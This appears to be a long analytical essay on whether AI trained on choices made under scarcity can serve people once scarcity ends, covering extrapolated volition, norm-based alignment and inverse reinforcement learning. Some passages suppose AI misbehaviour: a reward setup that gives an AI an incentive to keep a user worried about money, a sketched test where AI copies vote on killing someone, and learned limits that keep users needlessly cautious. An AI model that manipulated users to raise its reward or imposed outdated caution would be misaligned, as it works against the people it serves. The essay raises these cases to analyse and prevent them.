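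Some philosophers had already said that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. But a fully informed nurse would not want to study anything, though studying might be very good for the actual nurse. As *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) describes his view, Peter Railton therefore held that something is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, considering her actual situation, would want her to want it.

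Railton's wording helps with scarcity too. A rich and informed version of the nurse would have no use for sick pay, but she would advise the real nurse to hold out for it as long as she might need it. Her advice would change once the danger had passed. An AI that followed this advice would not take away a poor woman's savings or build up savings for a rich one. The approach also fits ordinary practice, since people already ask themselves what they would think if some emotion weren't blinding them, as Carlsmith (2021) points out in *On the limits of idealized values*.

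Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. To compare two lives, a fully informed adviser would have to experience each one, but living the first would change how the second felt. Wiping her memory in between would prevent that, but then she couldn't compare them. Rosati (1995) objected that full information might change someone so much that her advice would have no authority over the original person.

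In the discussion of Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky replied to Sobel that the adviser needn't live the lives, because an AI could predict what they would be like and judge the predictions by the person's present values. He argued that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but that this is no reason to give him any now.

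This works well for heroin but less well for scarcity. Judging all the nurse's possible lives by her present values means relying partly on the fears that the AI was supposed to discount.

### Evolutionary debunking

Scarcity may have shaped some of the nurse's values long before she was born. Her ancestors were often hungry and in danger, and natural selection favoured attitudes that helped them survive and have children. Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that any plan to align AI with human values has to deal with this.

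Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any grounds for it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection like the pill. If selection produced a value because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, and would have done so whether or not the value was correct, then our holding it is no evidence that it is correct. Some philosophers use the argument against particular values, such as retribution or favouring our own species, and others use it against morality as a whole.

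Aiming at what people would want doesn't settle whether values learned under scarcity still apply, because people may want an AI to consider where their values came from. Dale and Saad ask us to suppose that moral facts are whatever our attitudes would settle on after fully informed reflection, and that someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If learning how evolution produced this belief would lead the person to drop it after such reflection, then evidence about its evolution is already evidence against it. A rule against waste was useful to hungry people, but an AI that could make food almost free would need to know whether the rule still applied.

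The pill undermines a belief about trees because that belief can be true or false. The nurse learned thrift from poverty, and this may undermine her conviction that waste is wrong in the same way. It doesn't undermine her fondness for mending coats, because a liking can't be true or false, and many harmless pleasures began in hardship.

Dale and Saad acknowledge that debunking arguments are extremely controversial, but an unsound argument could still change a powerful AI's values. An AI that learned to discount tribal loyalties might go on to discount friendship and family. Dale and Saad think it better for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because a wrong change could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't fix an AI that was already dangerous.

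They propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which would act only when most or all of its members agreed. In a test they sketch, three copies of GPT-4 would read fabricated evidence that evolution explains our belief that early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent it.

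Such a parliament would also be slow to give up values that abundance had made pointless. That delay seems acceptable, because a nurse with savings she doesn't need has lost very little compared with one whose AI has reasoned that it no longer needs to care whether she lives.

### A frugal person extrapolated by two routes

The result of extrapolation may depend on which conditions the AI changes first. Suppose the nurse's frugality is a habit with a strength of 6 out of 10. Years of wealth halve the strength of a habit, since she no longer needs to practise it, but not of a principle. When she reflects on a habit of strength 5 or more, she cares enough to find reasons for it and adopts it as a principle. She drops anything weaker. She therefore stays frugal if she reflects before becoming wealthy, but not if she becomes wealthy first, because her habit has weakened to 3 by the time she reflects.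 These numbers and rules are invented, but wealth and reflection do seem to change people in these ways.

If wealth comes first, her frugality falls to 3. When she then reflects on it, she associates it with night shifts and unpaid bills, and gives it up. She replaces a coat whenever she tires of it. If reflection comes first, her frugality is still at 6. She decides that people who own few things pay more attention to them, and makes this a principle. Becoming wealthy then doesn't change her frugality, and she keeps mending her coat even though machines would make her a new one in a minute.

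Both women know the same facts and have heard the same arguments. The first thinks the second is treating hardship as a virtue, while the second thinks the first chose as she did because she was comfortable. The order would matter less if the strength of her attachment to frugality had started at 4, because she would drop it by either route, or at 10, because she would keep it by either. The order is decisive only for attachments of middling strength, which may well include many of the habits people learned from scarcity.

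Arbital suggests a way to choose between the routes. An AI shouldn't simply predict what people will think in a thousand years, since by then they might have accidentally put themselves into a state of bliss. It needs a way to tell which changes are improvements, such as those that come from learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. Losing a habit through disuse involves none of these, so this test favours reflecting first. But then the nurse reflects while she is still poor and afraid, and extrapolating her was meant to get away from those conditions.

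The AI could ask her which order she would trust. Yudkowsky's proposal includes something like this, since he wanted to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. But she would still be answering as a frightened nurse. Yudkowsky thought this was unavoidable, because extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self".

Another reply is to follow both routes and act only where they agree. The AI would then make new coats available, keep needles and thread available too, and let her choose. Yudkowsky was content to try two orders of evaluation in search of a coherent answer. He also accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, and didn't mind which one humanity reached as long as it was a good place to live. That attitude is reasonable for coats but less comforting for irreversible choices, such as how many new people to create,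 because an AI can't keep every option open.

### An adviser who has never known want

"What she would want without scarcity" can mean two things. The AI might model the nurse as she is now but secure from now on, or it might model her as if she had never been poor. If she had never been poor, she might not have gone into nursing or had this daughter. Rosati's objection is strongest against the second reading, because it is hard to see why the real nurse should adopt the wishes of someone so different from her.

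Even the first woman might lose touch with her old life after a few centuries of ease. Sobel's last objection was that an adviser used to near-perfection might conclude that the real person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky suspected that this confuses a poor life with the pain of falling into one. In experiments, losses typically hurt 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. If the adviser's life is worth 100 and the nurse's is worth 40, the adviser would feel the drop of 60 as strongly as a gain of 120 to 150. The nurse would welcome a rise from 40 to 50. So the adviser should compare outcomes rather than gains and losses, and should have an accurate model of how the nurse would react to each outcome.

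Another participant in that discussion answered more simply that the adviser would recommend raising the nurse to the adviser's own level. Abundance makes this more plausible because the means to do it would exist.

An adviser can predict someone's reactions perfectly and still not see how much they matter. She might know that the nurse would weep at losing her mother's cheap ring, but think this silly because any machine could make a better one. Shemmer argues that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to me, which offers partial protection against this mistake. An AI that respected that limit would give the nurse only wishes whose point she could come to see. It would also have to wait for her to understand, which might delay some real improvements for a long time.

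### Whether reflection converges

Even if each person's reflection had a single end point, different people might reach different ones. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, trace much alignment research to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. The axiom holds that rational agents would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs, values or plans if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 essay as an example.

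Leibo and colleagues compare the convergence axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. They think AI researchers can do without convergence, just as geometers can replace Euclid's assumption and get a different but equally consistent geometry. They also doubt that the axiom is true. People disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, and some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think, and are free from domination.

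This criticism of Yudkowsky is only partly right. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find, and he designed his proposal to handle disagreement. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying that "coherent" means the AI should act on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, not that the wishes will cohere.

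This doesn't address Leibo and colleagues' second objection, that giving idealised wishes authority over people's actual wishes treats real disagreements as errors to filter out. Someone who has thought hard about fairness and still disagrees with her neighbours may not accept that a wiser version of her should speak in her place.

There is little evidence on whether people's values would converge under the conditions Yudkowsky described. Researchers have only studied disagreements among people who were mortal, short of time and in competition with others, and those disagreements might disappear under abundance. The evidence for convergence is even weaker than the evidence against it, because nobody has observed people reflecting under anything like Yudkowsky's conditions.

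Abundance might even reduce agreement. Forethought points out that people with different aims all want health and wealth. So their extrapolated wishes should agree most about ending poverty and disease, and least about what to do afterwards. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that people would want an AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid" but not to do humanity's work for it. Such an AI would make the nurse secure and then let her decide whether to keep mending her coat.

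## The view that AI should follow revisable norms instead of satisfying preferences

An AI that extrapolates the nurse's wishes still tries to satisfy a set of preferences, though perhaps a better set. Some researchers think an AI should instead do a particular job well, by standards that the people affected have agreed on, and that those people should change the standards when the world changes. They think preferences, real or idealised, are the wrong kind of target, and that nobody should build an AI to maximise them in a world unlike the one that produced them. On this view, the nurse's AI would stop building up her savings because people had dropped the rule about emergency funds, and it would not need a theory of what a wiser nurse would want.

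Ordinary life already works roughly like this. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* observes that hardly anyone has much idea of other people's "values on reflection". A colleague who covers the nurse's shift only needs to know what colleagues owe each other. One reader replied that we get by without knowing others' values on reflection only because we rarely put other people through a major distribution shift. Abundance would be such a shift, so norms would have to provide more guidance there than they do on a hospital ward.

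### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the case in most detail. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI by that standard.
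- An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Against the first thesis, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reasons for the ranking. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, so an AI that doesn't know the reasons can't reliably predict what people would want when the options are new. They propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates each option by several separate standards, weighs the results against one another where possible, and then decides.

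Suppose the nurse compares two jobs by pay, security and how much good she would do. The first job scores 8, 2 and 7, and the second scores 5, 9 and 4. She weighs the three standards equally and picks the second job, by 18 points to 17. If abundance makes pay and security irrelevant, the first job wins by 7 to 4 on the good she would do. An AI that had stored only her choice would steer her to the wrong job. One that had stored her scores on each standard could weigh them again, though it would still have to find out that pay and security no longer mattered to her.

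Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, since a slightly better salary abroad wouldn't decide the matter. A utility function gives each option a number, so it must either rank one above the other or make them exactly equal. Abundance would end this dilemma by ending poverty. But because they lack money, people also never face many choices between very different lives, and the nurse would face more of these choices once she could afford any life she liked.

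Defenders of the second thesis argue that traders could exploit any agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. They also object that expected utility theory explains how to pursue preferences but not which ones are worth having. The theory can't help anyone decide whether the nurse's thrift still deserves any weight.

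The third thesis looks safer if the AI serves the preferences a person would have with better information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, because it corrects mistakes about the facts. The solution fails when a person's values drift, or when she has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, because her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones. An AI that served whatever she preferred at the time might change her preferences in ways she would not have wanted.

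On the fourth thesis, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparing one person's gain with another's loss requires a moral argument that utility theory can't supply. They also doubt that any developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner for all humanity, and think an attempt would more likely impose its creators' values on everyone else.

### Standards for each role

They propose instead aligning each AI with standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to an ideal of good assistance. They argue that developers already do this more than their language suggests. A rater who marks an answer as helpful is judging how good it is as an answer, rather than reporting what she wants from life. The rater who preferred an emergency fund to six months with a cello may only have thought it better financial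 advice. If so, preference data is evidence about a standard, and a reward model trained on it is unlikely to work outside the contexts in which raters judged the answers.

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a good assistant allows for what it doesn't know about a person and doesn't carry her preferences from one context to another without good reason. When she can't compare two options, it helps her understand them and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It leaves her values free to change but doesn't manipulate them, and it refuses to harm other people on her behalf. Because it doesn't carry preferences over without good reason, such an assistant would ask the nurse whether she wants to save in a world without illness or debt, instead of inferring it from her years of saving.

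Developers might hope to get the same result from a reward function that changes with each request. But such a function can give an AI a reason to keep people in need. Let s be the state of the world at each step and c the request in force. If the AI cares about its total reward over time, its utility is

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Suppose the AI earns 9 points each time it balances the nurse's budget, but only 4 each time it helps her decide what to do with her free time, which is harder to do well. It earns more when she asks about money, so it gains by keeping her worried about money even when she has plenty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building an AI with deliberate gaps in its preferences. It would rank the ways of handling a given series of requests but would not rank one series against another, so it would have no reason to influence what she asked for. They admit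 it is unclear how to engineer this at scale.

They want everyone with a stake in an AI to help negotiate its standards, and they think the results should be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The majority doesn't always win. Most users might enjoy an AI that generates copyrighted stories, for example, but the copyright holders could have a veto. The approach doesn't require unusual benevolence, because self-interested parties can all gain from an agreement. People should also find it easier to agree on rules of conduct than on a single scale for ranking every possible future.

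### What developers have written down

Some developers now publish the standards they want their models to meet. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic expects that if people share widely in the economic benefits of AI, they will have more freedom and resources to learn, create, explore and spend time with those they love. The document has no separate rules for such a world, but some of its general rules would apply there. Claude should consider people's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, and should let people rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection.

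That last rule would let the nurse hand over all her chores if she was happy to on reflection. But to apply it, Claude has to estimate what she would think after reflecting, which is extrapolating her volition on a small scale. So a role's norms can include an idealised preference, and the two approaches are less separate than their supporters suggest. Anthropic also expects to change the constitution in important ways as its understanding improves.

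The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec mostly cover whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict, and which default behaviours a user may change. They contain almost nothing about what people would need from an AI once they were rich and safe. A user whose life has changed can still ask for different help, but only if she realises she can.

### Changing the rules when conditions change

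A rule attached to a role is easier to change than a person's whole set of preferences. Suppose the standards for financial assistants include advising clients to keep six months' pay in reserve, because clients can lose their jobs or fall ill. If neither can leave anyone without an income any more, people can delete that rule and keep the rule about honesty. They could not remove thrift as cleanly from a reward model that had learned it from thousands of comparisons about other things. A theorem about AI systems with incomplete goals also supports updating them regularly.

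Leibo and colleagues borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who said moral progress is more like sewing together a large quilt than getting a clearer view of something true and deep. People can replace a worn patch without knowing how the whole quilt should look.

Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. With the turmoil of the twentieth century in mind, Cave proposes a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope" and explores how advanced AI could help establish the conditions for people to flourish. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* takes a more sceptical view of utopias, because each generation has been confident in its own utopia and later generations have found it dreadful. It recommends aiming for a waystation, a society from which people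 could go on to something better.

The two proposals seem compatible, since people can secure the conditions for flourishing without deciding how anyone should flourish. But the most familiar conditions are health, income and safety, which abundance would already supply. Humility about how people should flourish still leaves open which rules would help a nurse who has all three.

### Bargaining without mutual need

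People can renegotiate a norm only if the other parties have some reason to listen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely partly on everyone continuing to cooperate because they would lose something by withdrawing from an agreement. Under abundance, whoever owns the machines might be able to withdraw without losing anything.

Suppose a hospital is worth 100 a day to its owners when the nurses work and 60 when they strike. The nurses can then insist on changes to the rules for AI on the wards, as long as the changes cost the owners less than 40 a day. Once machines can do all the nursing, a strike costs the owners nothing. The nurses may still have votes and friends, but they have lost the threat that made the owners negotiate. Likewise, if one group controlled every powerful AI, others could propose new norms but couldn't insist on them. *Notes on dynamism, power, and virtue* quotes an essay in which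 Helen Toner argues that preventing an AI catastrophe by massively concentrating power would not count as success. She thinks a good future needs room for decentralised experiments and spontaneous adjustment.

People might also have the power to renegotiate their norms but never do it. David Hume thought that property rules would be useless if everything were plentiful, and comfortable people may well forget about rules that burden them little. A leftover rule about emergency funds would do no great harm, but a rule that assistants must always urge people to take the safest option could still discourage them from climbing mountains centuries after doctors had learned to repair any injury.

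Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that disagreement matters less when an AI barely affects anyone but its user, because different people's AIs can then follow different rules. More of life might be like this under abundance, since the nurse's savings would no longer affect whether her daughter could eat. People would still have to agree about things that stay scarce, such as land and political power, and the strong have the least reason to compromise on these.

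When agreements are missing or incomplete, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI could follow the norms people *would* agree to. But somebody has to decide how much power the imagined bargainers have, and whether the nurse among them is poor and frightened or already secure. A frightened nurse would accept worse terms. Hypothetical agreement therefore has the same problem as extrapolated volition, and its answer also depends on everyone else's imagined circumstances.

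### A conservative case for keeping limits

Some alignment researchers with conservative views want AI to protect existing norms and institutions. They complain that most visions of a good future treat disagreement and disappointment as faults to remove. A child whose parents won't let her stay out late is unhappy, but the rule also shows her that they care about her. Discipline, loyalty and personal growth all involve some discomfort, so an AI that removed all discomfort would remove them too. These researchers want AI to help communities maintain their norms and manage their disputes rather than eliminate them. They draw on agonistic democracy, the view that conflict is valuable in politics and that institutions should contain it rather than end it.

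In the debate that followed, a defender of the idea claimed that people want scarcity and conflict, so material abundance would only change what they fight over. Their evidence was that people now regard internet access and washing machines as bare necessities, though their ancestors could not have had either. This suggests that wants grow with wealth, but it doesn't show that people want scarcity, because someone who buys a washing machine wants clean clothes. Games are better evidence, since chess players do seek out rules that make winning harder. But they choose those rules and can stop playing, unlike a poor person who has to pay rent.

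Another participant suggested that conservatism suits scarcity. People defending themselves against a horde of zombies need loyalty, strict rules and proven methods, while people with plenty can safely share and experiment. If that is right, the norms these researchers most want to keep may be among the first to become obsolete. Other critics doubted that the norms could survive once AI made people less dependent on one another. Communities that kept their old rules might also lose resources to communities that dropped them. The conservatives answered that they were first trying to work out what kind of future to want, and had not claimed to know how to reach it.

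They also made their claim more persuasive by narrowing it. They said that a solution that bypasses the people involved may destroy something those people value, not that conflict is good in itself. Suppose the nurse and her sister disagree about how to look after their father. An AI might predict the compromise they would reach after a month of arguments and put it into effect on the first day. The sisters would be spared the arguments, but they would not have made the decision together, and they might understand each other less well afterwards.

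### Norms that scarcity shaped

People also made their norms under scarcity, so norms may not guide AI any better than preferences would in a world of plenty. Copyright, for example, helps pay writers who need an income, and queuing rules ration things in short supply. Norms also have no better a moral record than preferences. Dale and Saad think humanity's record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, but the accepted norms in many societies permitted slavery for much of history.

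One reply is that people can ask what a rule is for. If copyright exists only to pay writers, they can abolish it once writers no longer need the money. If it also expresses respect for an author's wishes about her own work, they have a reason to keep it. People can't examine a reward score in this way, because it doesn't record the raters' reasons.

This reply works better for written rules than for what a model learns from them. Developers could delete the rule about emergency funds and find that the model still recommended them, because the cautious answer had been the helpful one in thousands of its training examples. Anyone who revised the rules would also have to check that the model's behaviour had changed, and replace the old examples if it hadn't.

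### People who can still judge and refuse

Revision also depends on people who notice when a rule has stopped serving them and can reject it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems help form people's preferences by influencing what they pay attention to and which actions come easily. So the nurse might approve of her assistant's rules only because years with the assistant had taught her to. Kanwal and Tran would treat alignment as the task of governing this influence, so that people's values develop in ways they endorse on reflection and AI systems don't manipulate them. But somebody still has to judge whether an endorsement is genuine, and years with an assistant may have shaped that person's judgment too.

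Medical ethics offers a partial model. Doctors can distinguish a patient's autonomous choice from one she makes under coercion or because of her illness, even without knowing which choice is best for her. A similar test for norms could check whether people understand a proposed rule, can describe an alternative, and could refuse the rule without losing anything they need. Abundance ought to make refusal easier. Today the nurse might accept bad rules for the AI on her ward because she can't afford to lose her job. With a secure income, she could refuse them. But if her income, food and medicine all came from the company that ran the AI, she would be less free to refuse than she is now.

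The conservatives' concern about disputes also applies here, because people who let AI settle all their disagreements may get out of practice at judging. A community could keep some decisions for itself even when an AI would make them faster. It could also make every rule for its AI systems expire after ten years unless residents voted to renew it. Forgotten rules would then lapse, but the votes would not give residents practice at judging if they asked their assistants how to vote.

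## Whether choices made under limits reveal what people want without them

An AI has to find out what people want from it, whether it follows norms or satisfies or extrapolates their preferences. Most of the evidence comes from choices people made when they had too little money or time, or were afraid. Developers can easily collect more of this evidence, but it is less clear whether any amount would show what the same people would choose without those limits.

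### Two people whose purchases match

Economists call this an identification problem. A type of evidence identifies a person's values if an unlimited amount of it would fit only one set of values. More observations of the same type reduce ordinary uncertainty, but they don't solve this problem.

Suppose A and B spend all their money on food and travel, which cost 1 a unit each. A's utility from f units of food and t units of travel is

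u_A = 20 ln(f) + t

B's is the same, except that B has had enough travel at 100 units:

u_B = 20 ln(f) + min(t, 100)

One more unit of food adds about 20/f, and one more unit of travel adds 1. Both people therefore buy food until they have 20 units and spend the rest on travel. Each buys 20 units of food and 40 of travel with a budget of 60, and 20 of food and 100 of travel with a budget of 120. Their purchases are identical at every budget from 20 to 120.

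Given 10,000, A spends 20 on food and 9,980 on travel, while B spends 9,900 on food (presumably better food, not more of it) and 100 on travel. An AI that had watched B shop for years could not determine whether it was serving A or B. Treating B as A would leave B with a utility of about 160 instead of 284, and treating A as B would leave A with 284 instead of 10,040.

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) studies when estimates converge on a person's true preference as the number of observed choices grows. Even a billion more purchases in the same range would not help distinguish A from B, because none of them would involve the options on which A and B differ.

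### Bounds from revealed preference

Economists can also study choices without assuming a formula for utility. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the one they bought. Afriat's *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964, published in a journal in 1967) shows how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Such a function exists as long as the revealed preferences don't run in a circle, as they would if someone chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. But if one function fits the purchases, many others usually do too.

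Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test choices for consistency, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand, all without assuming a formula for preferences or demand. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* describes this kind of recovery as bounding the preferences that could explain the choices.

These bounds are informative within the observed range. With 120 to spend, A and B each buy 20 food and 100 travel when they could have had 60 of each, so both prefer the bundle they bought. Two other bundles cost 200 each: 20 food with 180 travel, and 100 food with 100 travel. Neither person could afford either one, and neither bundle has more of both goods, so their purchases don't reveal that A would prefer the first and B the second.

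For a budget of 10,000 at the same prices, the method doesn't rule out any way of dividing the money, from all food to all travel. Nobody could afford a bundle that costs 10,000 before, so nobody has turned one down, and any choice is consistent with what A and B have bought. To make a forecast, an economist has to add an assumption, such as that people will go on spending extra money as they did before, which gives the right forecast for A but not for B.

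### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which involves inferring the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. Stuart Russell proposed the idea in 1998. An AI that had correctly inferred the nurse's goal could find new ways to achieve it after her surroundings changed, when copying her old behaviour would no longer work.

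The learner is given the situations an agent was in, what the agent did in each, and some information about what each action leads to. It then looks for a reward that would make this behaviour the best available. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Researchers usually avoid this useless answer by assuming that the agent picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best one. For two actions, the difference between their rewards determines the odds of picking each, by the same formula that turns a reward model's scores into a probability. The learner can then use the formula to infer how much better an action is from how often the agent picks it.

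A second ambiguity remains under this assumption. Suppose the nurse takes a bus to choir practice. Perhaps singing is worth 10 points to her and the bus ride nothing, or she loves buses and singing is worth nothing to her. As long as the bus is the only way to reach the choir and goes nowhere else, both explanations predict the same behaviour. Researchers call this potential shaping. A learner can move reward from a later step to an earlier one that leads to it without changing what the agent should do. The second explanation predicts that the nurse would still take the bus even if a machine could take her to choir practice instantly.

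*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under the usual assumption about the agent, behaviour in fixed surroundings identifies a reward except for potential shaping (a type of change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour) and whatever the agent would gain or lose in situations it never enters. Nobody has entered most of the situations that would make up a life without illness, debt or drudgery.

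### What a learner recovers if it ignores a limit

The bus example involves no shortage of anything. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when the agent also faces limits. They prove that, under some technical conditions, an agent with a limit behaves exactly like an agent without one whose reward is

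r − ξc

Here r is the true reward for an action, c is how much of the allowance the action uses, and ξ is the limit's shadow price. A learner that ignores the limit recovers this mixture instead of r, so it predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly only while the limit is in place.

Their simplest example has two actions with true rewards of 0 and 2, and the agent may take the second at most three quarters of the time. Suppose the first action is an evening at home and the second is an evening at choir, which the nurse's rota allows on three evenings out of four. Without the rota she would sing on 88% of evenings, since 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88. With the rota she sings on 75%, the most it allows.

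A learner that doesn't know about the rota infers the difference in reward that would produce 75%, which is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The true difference is 2, and the missing 0.90 is the rota's shadow price. When the rota ends, the learner predicts she will keep singing on 75% of evenings, but she sings on 88%.

A learner that accounts for the rota avoids this mistake but still can't predict how often she will sing without it. It can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10. A difference of 1.10, a mild preference for choir over television, would have her singing on 75% of evenings once she is free, while a difference of 5, a very strong one, would have her singing on 99%. If the rota had allowed nine evenings in ten, it would not have affected her choices, and the learner would have found the true difference of 2.

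If we know about the rota, we can at least predict that she will want to sing no less without it. This prediction depends on the rota limiting only one activity. A budget covers everything a person buys, so raising it could lead to more travel, as it does for A, or more food, as it does for B.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then prove that learned rewards carry over to arbitrary new limits and to slightly different dynamics (the rules by which actions lead to outcomes) only if the learner has recovered them up to a constant. This means that every reward that fits the behaviour must differ from the true one by the same amount everywhere. The two explanations of the bus ride fail this test because one gives the ride 10 more points than the other does and the singing 10 fewer.

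This standard is demanding because it requires the rewards to work under every possible limit. To lift only the rota, someone would need to know just the difference between two rewards. But abundance would lift many limits and change what most actions lead to, so the general result seems more relevant here than the exception.

They also tested what happened when the limits were lifted. An agent moved around a grid of 36 squares, two of which carried a reward, and could spend only about 2% of its time in each of two restricted areas. The learners received an exact description of its behaviour, so there was no sampling error. One learner ignored the limits and could attach a reward to any square. Its score was 0.01 below the agent's with the limits in place, but fell short by 0.59 once they were lifted. Testing it only under the original limits would have missed most of this error.

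A learner that knew about the limits fell short by just 0.0017 after they were removed. Another also knew that only squares along the edge could hold a reward, and it matched the agent almost exactly. So in this small world, most of the shortfall came from not knowing that the limits existed. Someone could tell an AI about the nurse's rota and salary, but listing everything that has ever limited her choices would be harder.

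### Fear that looks like dislike

Danger can produce the same mistake. Suppose the nurse enjoys cycling to work 2 points more than taking the bus, but the risk from traffic takes away 3 points. Cycling is then 1 point worse, so by the same formula she cycles on 27% of days. A learner that ignored the traffic would infer that she mildly dislikes cycling, because a colleague who has no fear of traffic but finds cycling a little dull would cycle just as often. If the roads became perfectly safe, she would cycle on 88% of days, but her AI would keep ordering the bus.

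Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate avoidance with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the lower one. An expert takes the longer route over the upper bridge. An agent trained in a simulator without the lion would take the lower bridge and be eaten in the real world. Their method gives the learner the aim of reaching the goal quickly, and the learner infers from the expert's detour that the lower bridge must be off limits. The learner survives, but because it has learned to avoid the bridge rather than the lion, it would still take the longer route if the lion died.

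Such a method may also learn to avoid more than the danger itself. A careful driver in a forest never hits a tree, and she never gets so close to one, at such a speed, that she can't be sure of missing it. Her driving looks the same whether she is avoiding only the trees or all of those situations as well. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal learner will mark the whole larger region as forbidden.

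The size of that region depends on the driver's abilities. Qadri and colleagues simulated a car steering around a round obstacle, once with strong controls and once with weak ones, and trained a learner on about 200 demonstrations of each. The obstacle was the same both times, but the learner marked a larger area as forbidden when the controls were weak.

Similarly, the nurse keeps savings so that she won't lose her flat. If a month of illness without pay would cost her $1,500, she will try never to let her balance fall below that, and an AI that watched her might learn that any lower balance is forbidden. If she then got sick pay of $1,200 for that month, a balance of $300 would be safe, but the AI would still try to keep $1,500 in her account.

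Qadri and colleagues find that limits learned from a less capable agent make a more capable one too cautious. Abundance would make people better able to recover from bad luck, so an AI that kept the old limits would probably be too cautious as well. Too much caution is better than too little, but over a few centuries people would miss a lot of pleasure because of it. The finding is less reassuring about new dangers, because people's past behaviour can't show how to avoid a danger that didn't yet exist.

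### Watching people under different limits

One remedy is to vary the limits. Suppose A and B each have 120 to spend and the price of travel falls by half. A now buys 10 food and 220 travel, while B buys 70 food and 100 travel. This one price change reveals a difference between them that no number of purchases at the old prices could have shown.

But a third person, C, who wants no more than 1,000 units of travel, would buy the same things as A in the sale. With 10,000 to spend at the original prices, C would buy 9,000 units of food and 1,000 of travel. Each new price extends the range in which the AI can tell people apart, but there is always someone who differs only beyond that range.

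Inverse reinforcement learning has a more hopeful version of this remedy, because several theoretical results show that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity about an agent's reward. For the nurse, it might be enough to watch what she does on an evening when the choir meets at her house and she doesn't need the bus.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to watch an expert. In one experiment, it could pick from 100 mazes in which the expert was heading for one of three goals. The best version of the method needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that saw 100 by taking the mazes in turn. This version often picked mazes with no solution. When walls blocked all the goals but left room to move, the expert wandered at random,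 which showed that it didn't care about any of the other squares. By the same logic, an AI could learn something from what the nurse does on evenings when everything she really enjoys is out of reach.

Villin and colleagues also tested learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. In the worst case, a learner that had watched the expert in only one environment did roughly two to six times worse than one that had chosen among ten, depending on how the ten differed. Variety helps, but they also prove that an error can remain when the new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the observed environments reveals. More demonstrations in the old environments can't reduce that error.

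*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers guarantees for moving from one environment to a particular new one, but as Villin and colleagues describe them, these hold only if the original data already cover the situations that will arise there. Existing data cannot fully meet that condition for a world of abundance. Developers can compare rich people with poor ones, and safe countries with dangerous ones, but everybody in the data grows old and expects to die. If some of the nurse's values matter only to someone with four hundred years ahead of her, developers cannot learn them from any existing environment.

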